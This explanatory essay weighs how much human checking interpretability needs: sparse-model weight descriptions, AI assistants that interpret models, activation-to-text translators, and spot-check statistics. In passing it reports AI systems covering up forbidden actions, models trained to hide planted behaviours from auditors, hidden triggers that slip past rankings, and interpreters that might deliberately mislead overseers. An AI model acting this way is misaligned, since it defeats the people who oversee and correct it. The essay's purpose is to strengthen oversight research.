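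| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one unseen slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Training a model to be sparse clearly made its weights easier for a machine to describe. Drori's sparse model had less than twice the dense model's rate on the original text, but more than six times its rate on the robust measure. Lasting differences between weights accounted for 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models. In Pythia they accounted for only 47%, so about half of the apparent differences there depended on which text the researchers used.

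The paper's abstract puts the share of weights with a single short description higher, at 12% to 31%. Those figures match no column of the results, and the paper does not show how they were calculated. They fall between the robust rates and the looser ones. The closest figure elsewhere in the paper is 20% to 30%, which applies only to sparse-model weights that have a large effect on predictions. The robust rates are the better guide for planning oversight, because an overseer needs descriptions that still work on untested text.

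The paper also concludes that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, which is true only if zero weights count as explained. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the rest have robust explanations, 99.15% of all its weights would count as explained. But zero weights don't need to be read, and 85% of the nonzero weights would still lack a reliable description.

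### The other 85 per cent

The robust rate is only about a quarter even for weights with a large effect on the model's predictions, so an overseer can't assume the missing weights are unimportant.

Part of the problem is the limited language of the rules, which can test nearby tokens but cannot easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in OpenAI's string-closing circuit, the best rule scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string. The best score rose to 0.83 when rules could also refer to the eight previous tokens. Other weights may have equally simple descriptions that the present tool cannot express.

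Better language models should also help. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four, and the share of weights that passed differed by up to 30 percentage points between them, with stronger models doing better. More attempts with the same language model would add little, since the pass rates for the sparse models levelled off at about 100 candidates.

Even a weight that passes is only partly explained. The "import" rule identifies where the weight matters, but not what it does there, such as whether it makes a particular word more or less likely. All the test text also came from the same source as the text used to write the rules, so a weight with a well-supported description could still do something else on an unusual input.

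At a robust rate of 15%, an overseer would have a usable rule for about 3,000 of the 20,000 connections in a sparse model, leaving about 17,000 without one. A harmful mechanism could lie among those 17,000, and nothing in the results suggests that harmful weights would be easier to describe than others.

Cammarata is much more optimistic, and about dense models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, attributes most of the improvement since 2023 to better tools and newer models, and argues that the neurons were never as tangled as researchers thought. The exact figure, Cammarata warns, depends on what counts as one job and how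 much weak activity is included.

The two results can both be right, because a neuron can have one recognisable function even if the many weights feeding into it have no short descriptions. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron looks like a detector for verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined its 20 strongest incoming weights and found that some raise its activity for those verbs, others lower it for verbs like "thought" and "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops. The label "speech verbs" describes what the neuron usually detects but not how it avoids responding to similar verbs. If 90% of a model's neurons had good labels, an overseer would have a useful overview of the model but would still not have read most of its connections.

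### Assistants that answer questions

A complete set of descriptions would itself be a lot to read. At ten seconds each, a million descriptions would take one person about 2,800 hours. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to investigate a model for an overseer and answer questions about it.

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the AI oversight organisation Transluce, argues in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* that developers should train AI assistants specifically to understand other models. The training task would be one that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about how the other model works, such as predicting what happens when someone changes that model's internal activity. A computer can generate the examples and mark the answers, so developers could improve the assistant by using more computing power, without a matching increase in human labour.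 Steinhardt expects such an assistant to become superhuman at understanding a model while remaining a specialist.

The understanding would be inside the assistant at first, so the design has to make it available to people. Steinhardt's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. Its encoder compresses the model's activity into a short list of concepts, and its decoder answers the overseer's questions using only that list. As in Steerling, people can inspect the list, but here it belongs to a separate system trained to explain the model. An answer can be wrong if the encoder left out something important.

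Steinhardt also suggests rewarding assistants for how well people perform after reading their answers. For example, an assistant might make claims that people can test. Since human time is scarce, another language model could stand in for the people during training. However, the assistant might then learn to write explanations that help language models but not people.

The proposal is meant to settle a dispute between researchers who want a complete account of neural networks and those who want tools for particular safety problems. Steinhardt thinks the first group's approach is indirect and may be impossible, and that the second group underrates how much a network's behaviour depends on parts working together. Under the proposal, the AI assistant would aim for the complete account, and people would ask it practical questions. There is little evidence so far that an assistant could produce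 such an account. Khan and colleagues' agents often failed when they had to check their own hypotheses about small circuits, which is a much smaller task than explaining a whole network.

### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical questions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

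One of Lindsey's reasons is that overseers may lose an easier source of information, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which people or programs can read. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

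The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a tool made from two copies of the model. The first copy turns a row of numbers from inside the model into a written explanation. The second reads only that explanation and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about what the numbers represent.

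This does not guarantee that the text is true. The training does not directly reward explanations for being readable or faithful, and the two copies could in principle settle on wording that works for them but misleads a person. However, in the team's tests, the explanations became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models studied.

The translation tool has already helped with a real audit. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's explanations showed cases in which the model's activity represented the situation as a test, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the data used to train the misbehaviour.

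Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on models in use, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools produce a separate explanation of the activity at each point in a text, so a person who spent ten seconds on each explanation would need nearly three hours to cover every token of a 1,000-token reply. In practice, people have to choose a few points to examine or have another AI system read the explanations first.

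These translations are post-hoc explanations, whatever model they describe. They let an overseer investigate the most capable models, which nobody can yet build in weight-sparse form, but they reintroduce the problem Rudin described, that an explanation is sometimes wrong with no sign of the error.

### What automation changes in the labour equation

If a machine describes some of a model's units well enough to spare people the work, the human labour becomes:

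*hours left = hours for a full human reading × (1 − share described) + hours spent checking the descriptions*

In this formula, the researcher time remaining depends on the share of connections described, not on the price of each description. Reading all 20,000 connections of a small sparse model would take about 2,200 researcher-days. With 15% described, about 1,900 days would remain, not counting time to check the descriptions. With 95% described, about 110 days would remain.

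Automation also makes repeated readings much cheaper. In the imaginary government office, two people reading 4.54 million rules a year took 45,400 hours, or about $2.3 million at $50 an hour. If a machine description of a rule costs the same as one of a feature, the agent with four revisions would cost about $27,000 with a small model, or up to $590,000 with the most capable ones. The higher price is still about a quarter of the human cost, but the saving is no larger because people can read a short rule in plain language quickly.

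Computing power can still limit machine reading as a model grows. With 100 candidate rules, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method needs up to 201 runs of an altered model for each weight, one with the weight off everywhere and two for each rule, not counting the later tests on unseen text. Ten million connections would need about two billion runs. Each run also takes longer in a larger model. A model with ten times as many connections that took ten times as long to run would need about 100 times as much computing to describe. The researchers tested a sample of each model's weights, which is enough to estimate how many are interpretable but not enough to find one harmful weight.

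With an assistant that answers questions, the amount of human labour depends on the number of questions instead of the number of units. An overseer who asked 200 questions about each new version and spent ten minutes on each answer would need about 33 hours, whether the model had a thousand connections or a trillion. This suits an overseer with specific questions, such as whether a model uses race or recognises when someone is testing it. The assistant would have to report faults that nobody has thought of without being asked.

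AI systems mostly save the time people would spend working out what a unit does. Someone still has to judge whether the unit should do that, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. A current language model may well have enough medical knowledge to flag that term, but a hospital would then rely on a second AI system to oversee the first.

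## What must people still check after a machine has read the model?

People still have to find out how often the machine's descriptions are wrong, and whether the model contains a serious fault that the descriptions miss. Estimating the error rate takes a few hours, whatever the size of the model. Finding a single bad unit by random checks can take almost as long as reading everything.

### What 300 clean checks prove

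A spot check is a person's check of a random sample of units or descriptions. Suppose that a share *p* of all the descriptions are wrong, and that the reader recognises every wrong one. The chance that *n* random checks find no error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

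*ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: if *n* random checks find no error, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This bound does not depend on the size of the model.

If one person checks 300 of Steerling-8B's 33,732 concept names at random and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. At a minute per name, this takes five hours. But about 337 names, or 1% of the total, could still be wrong, and the chance that the sample includes any particular wrong name is 300 ÷ 33,732, or 0.9%.

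| Units in the model | Checks to show errors are below 1% | Chance that these include one particular bad unit | Checks for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 950 |
| 33,732 | 300 | 0.9% | 32,045 |
| 1 million | 300 | 0.03% | 950,000 |
| 10 million | 300 | 0.003% | 9.5 million |

A reader can therefore check average quality with little work, whatever the model's size, but the work of finding a rare fault grows in proportion to the model. A fault takes fewer checks to find if it involves several units and any one of them would reveal it. With ten such units among the 33,732, a reader needs about 8,700 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

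Real samples usually contain some errors. When Guide Labs had people rate the machine's names for 34 concepts, 21% of the ratings were 3 or lower out of 5. Even if all 34 names had been perfect, the rule of three would only have put the error rate below about 9%, or roughly 3,000 wrong names. A sample with errors gives an estimate instead of an upper limit. If a reader found 30 wrong names in 300, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 13%.

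### Three researchers and 16,384 features

The one-minute figure now has some support. The three interpretability researchers in *DECODE* spent an average of 45 to 56 seconds judging whether machine-written explanations fitted a feature. For each feature, they could see 20 passages that activated it and explanations by three language models. They took another 50 to 65 seconds to decide what was wrong with a poor explanation.

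Each researcher made 138 to 168 judgements in about two hours. Software extended these judgements to the remaining features by assuming that features with similar statistics have similar problems. Using this method, all three concluded that only about half of the features had good explanations. Most of the others responded to passages with no coherent pattern, so a better explanation would not have helped.

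To test the results, one of the paper's authors spent about eight hours relabelling 233 of the features with help from a language model. Against these labels, a method using only automatic scores identified just 10% of the incoherent features and passed 58% of them as well explained. The researchers' results identified 67% to 87% of the incoherent features, but also rejected more of the good explanations. Human checking therefore found incoherent features that the scores mostly missed.

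The software did badly at extending the researchers' judgements. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and all five categories of result count equally, the researchers' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the software's extensions 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features were unusually difficult because the system had picked many of them for being ambiguous, so the software may do better on ordinary ones. The reference labels were also one person's opinion. Still, an organisation can't assume that software will reliably extend a hundred or so human judgements to thousands of units.

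The order in which people looked at the evidence also mattered. One researcher read the machine's explanations before the passages and later had to reverse three judgements. For one feature, the explanations suggested "missing", but the researcher found few matches and marked the explanations as inadequate. A closer look turned up phrases that fit, such as "citation omitted". The two researchers who studied the passages first made no such reversals. This is weak evidence from three people, but it agrees with the apartment experiment, in which people did better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's.

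### A correct description can still mislead

*Semantic Regexes* tested what people understand from descriptions that are already accurate. The researchers gave 24 AI specialists descriptions of 12 features in GPT-2. For each feature, the specialists wrote three phrases they expected to activate it and one similar phrase they expected not to. The researchers then ran the phrases through the model to check the predictions.

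Some descriptions were in ordinary English, and others used a compact notation that specifies exact words, forms of a word or categories such as "colour". People did at least as well with the notation as with English on nine of the 12 features.

Extra detail in the English versions caused some of the mistakes. One feature responded to the words "expected to", and its description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation about future events. A participant assumed that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature, but the sentence activated it strongly. The notation misled people by being too brief. For "days of the week", it led many to write a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly because the feature responded mainly to days within full sentences.

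The study was small, and its participants were not asked to spot wrong descriptions. But it shows that checking whether a description is true is separate from checking whether a reader has understood it. Having readers predict new cases, as in this study, tests both at once.

### Better than checking at random

An overseer who knows where harm is most likely can start there. Steerling's list has 46 concepts for demographic groups and alignment. Three people could each spend ten minutes on every one of these, for a combined 23 hours, and then check a random sample of the rest.

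People could also start with the units that most affect the output, since many connections hardly matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. That could reduce the computation needed for ranking, since a computer can read connections without running an experiment on every feature. But a ranking by average effect would put a hidden trigger near the bottom, because it does nothing on almost all text. Ranking by the largest observed effect would be safer, though it still depends on the test text containing the trigger.

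Machines can also flag doubtful names for people to check. Several language models could describe each unit independently, and people could look only where the descriptions disagree. If the machines flagged 5% of Steerling's names, one person could check those 1,687 names in about 28 hours, compared with 562 hours for the full list. Another five hours would cover a random 300 of the unflagged names. If all 300 were right, probably fewer than about 320 of the unflagged names would be wrong. One of the researchers in *DECODE* asked for a similar check, using a random sample of the features that the software had labelled with confidence.

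### Measuring what the checkers miss

The rule of three assumes a perfect reader. If a reader recognises only a share *d* of wrong descriptions, a clean sample proves less:

*highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)*

In the census study, data scientists found a quarter of the faults that required reading a graph. A reader who was no better at spotting wrong concept names could check 300 names and find no errors, even if 4% of all the names, or about 1,350, were wrong.

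An organisation can measure *d* by giving 100 concepts the names of similar concepts, mixing them in with the rest and counting how many the readers catch. If they caught 60, finding no errors in 300 of the original names would put the error rate below about 1.7%, or roughly 560 wrong names. The planted errors should be about as subtle as real ones, since readers who catch a cookery label on an algebra concept may still miss a slightly wrong algebra label.

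*AuditBench* (2026) tests how well an AI agent with different sets of tools can find hidden behaviours in 56 language models. Researchers trained the models to have these behaviours and, in many cases, not to admit to them. Some tools that performed well alone did not help the agent, and the most effective tools generated varied prompts instead of examining the model's internals. The way researchers had planted a behaviour also greatly affected how easily the agent found it, so a detection rate for behaviours planted one way may not apply to those planted another way.

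Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools for reading a model's internal activity, all of which had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. This test used unexpected behaviours that had arisen naturally. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions.

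Karvonen and colleagues think a planted behaviour often leaves an obvious clue, such as a secret word that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the prompt. Natural behaviours usually depend on something already in the prompt, and the tools rarely identified which part mattered. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's written explanations included an explicit cause only 0.6% of the time. The experiment used AI agents as readers, so people might get more from the tools, but these results are a reason to treat detection rates on planted faults as optimistic.

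### Errors that a larger sample would not catch

Every check uses a sample of units and, for each unit, a sample of passages in which it is active. Checking more units does not make up for reading too few passages per unit. If a description fits 20 random passages, the unit could still do something else in up to about 14% of the cases where it is active. If it does something else only once in 1,000 cases, the reader has a 2% chance of seeing an example in those 20 passages. If the description is a precise rule, a computer can test it on millions of passages, but the test will still miss behaviour that occurs only on kinds of text nobody included.

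Other errors appear only when a reader compares features. One researcher in *DECODE* found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each explanation looked accurate alone, but comparing them showed that the model's activity had been split at an arbitrary point. The 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, so the researchers used software to select pairs of similar features.

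The machine that writes the descriptions and the machine that judges them can also make the same mistake. This was a risk with Steerling's concept names, and in *DECODE* the language model that scored all the explanations had written a third of them. Using a judge from another company helps only partly, because language models learn from much of the same text. If both models misunderstand a technical term, the score will be high and more machine scoring will not reveal the problem, so a person who knows the subject has to look at the original evidence.

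Interpreters that translate internal activity into free text raise a further problem because they are also opaque. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four publicly released tools of the kind that Anthropic uses in its audits. A language model that saw only the explanations answered 79% to 86% of multiple-choice questions about the original text correctly. Yet 76% to 93% of the individual claims in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted by that text. For example, when one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the explanation correctly conveyed that the text was about somebody's real name but offered three wrong names.

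These figures do not mean that three quarters of the claims were false, because a claim about what the model is planning could be true without any support in the text, and another language model did the judging. But claims that go beyond the text are harder to check. A person can check a claim about the text in seconds by reading the text, but an auditor mostly wants to know things that the text does not reveal, such as whether the model suspects a test.

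When Lek and colleagues trained such tools themselves, the explanations became more useful but less reliable with more training. The training rewards text that helps a second network reconstruct the model's activity, and a wrong name can help if it is the right kind of name. A modified training method kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which can help avoid false claims.

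The researchers also tested the interpreter on cases with known answers. In one test, a small language model answered a multiple-choice question after seeing a misleading hint. The researchers removed the hint to see whether it had caused the wrong answer, then checked whether the interpreter's explanation gave the right cause. The interpreter's performance on this test improved early in training and then stopped improving, and none of the changes they made to the method clearly raised it. An organisation that relies on an interpreter could run similar tests on each new version, which would take little human time.

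A capable interpreter might also mislead its overseers deliberately, so people need some evidence that does not pass through it.

### Does readable design still matter once machines read?

Building a model that people can read may seem unnecessary if machines can read any model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* comes close to this view, although Steinhardt does not argue against readable models. He values short lists of features because people can inspect them, but the list belongs to the AI assistant, so the model being studied can stay opaque. This approach would avoid the extra computing that weight-sparse training needs, and it would work on the most capable models.

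The best argument for this side is that people can test many of the assistant's claims by running the model. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was explaining a short program that picks a random number. It wrote that the result would be between 2 and 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. An AI investigator proposed that the names of two values in the program, "max" and "min", caused the error. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30. Anyone can repeat that experiment without understanding the model's weights, and a complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

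But experiments are much better at confirming that something happens than at ruling it out. Suppose the assistant reports that a loan model never uses an applicant's gender. If changing the gender on 3,000 random applications changed none of the decisions, gender could still matter for up to one applicant in 1,000, and perhaps for more among applicants unlike those in the sample. With a readable model, a person can rule out any direct use of gender by looking once at the formula.

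Supporters of readable design can use machine reading to their advantage, because finding a fault often takes far longer than confirming it. A model with 5,000 rules has about 12.5 million pairs, and checking them all for contradictions would take a person more than 400,000 hours at two minutes per pair. A machine could search every pair and report the 20 most suspicious, which a person could check in 40 minutes. The person can compare each claim with the rules themselves, unlike with the separate explanations that Rudin criticised, so the machine can be useful even if it isn't trustworthy.

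Guide Labs builds a similar test into its definition of an inherently interpretable model. The model's account of a prediction must forecast what will happen when somebody changes one of its parts:

*|predicted change in score − observed change in score| ≤ a small tolerance*

In Steerling's last step, the tolerance is zero because the score is a plain sum. In the earlier invented example, the concept for treating infections contributed 3.6 to a score of 5.5 for "antibiotics". Removing it must leave 1.9, which a computer can confirm immediately. Because the list of names is fixed, people can also reuse their checks of it. Guide Labs contrasts this with sparse autoencoders, which can produce different features when retrained from a different random start.

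However, these easy checks cover only the readable part of the model. People can use the arithmetic to confirm how much a concept contributed, but not that its name is complete or that the network was right to activate it. Steerling's concept layer is already a small part of the model, and Guide Labs expects the same design to take up less than 1% of a model as large as today's leading ones. Claims about the rest would need the same experiments as claims about any opaque model. A list of 20 suspicious pairs also doesn't show what the machine missed, so people would still need to make random checks and test the machine with planted faults.

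Which side is right depends mostly on how much of the model people can read. If a hospital is choosing between two equally accurate pneumonia models, machine reading gives it another reason to pick the readable one, because a doctor can confirm the machine's warning about asthma by looking at one graph. A company that runs a large language model has no such graph for most of what the model does, so it will have to test most of the machine's claims by experiment.
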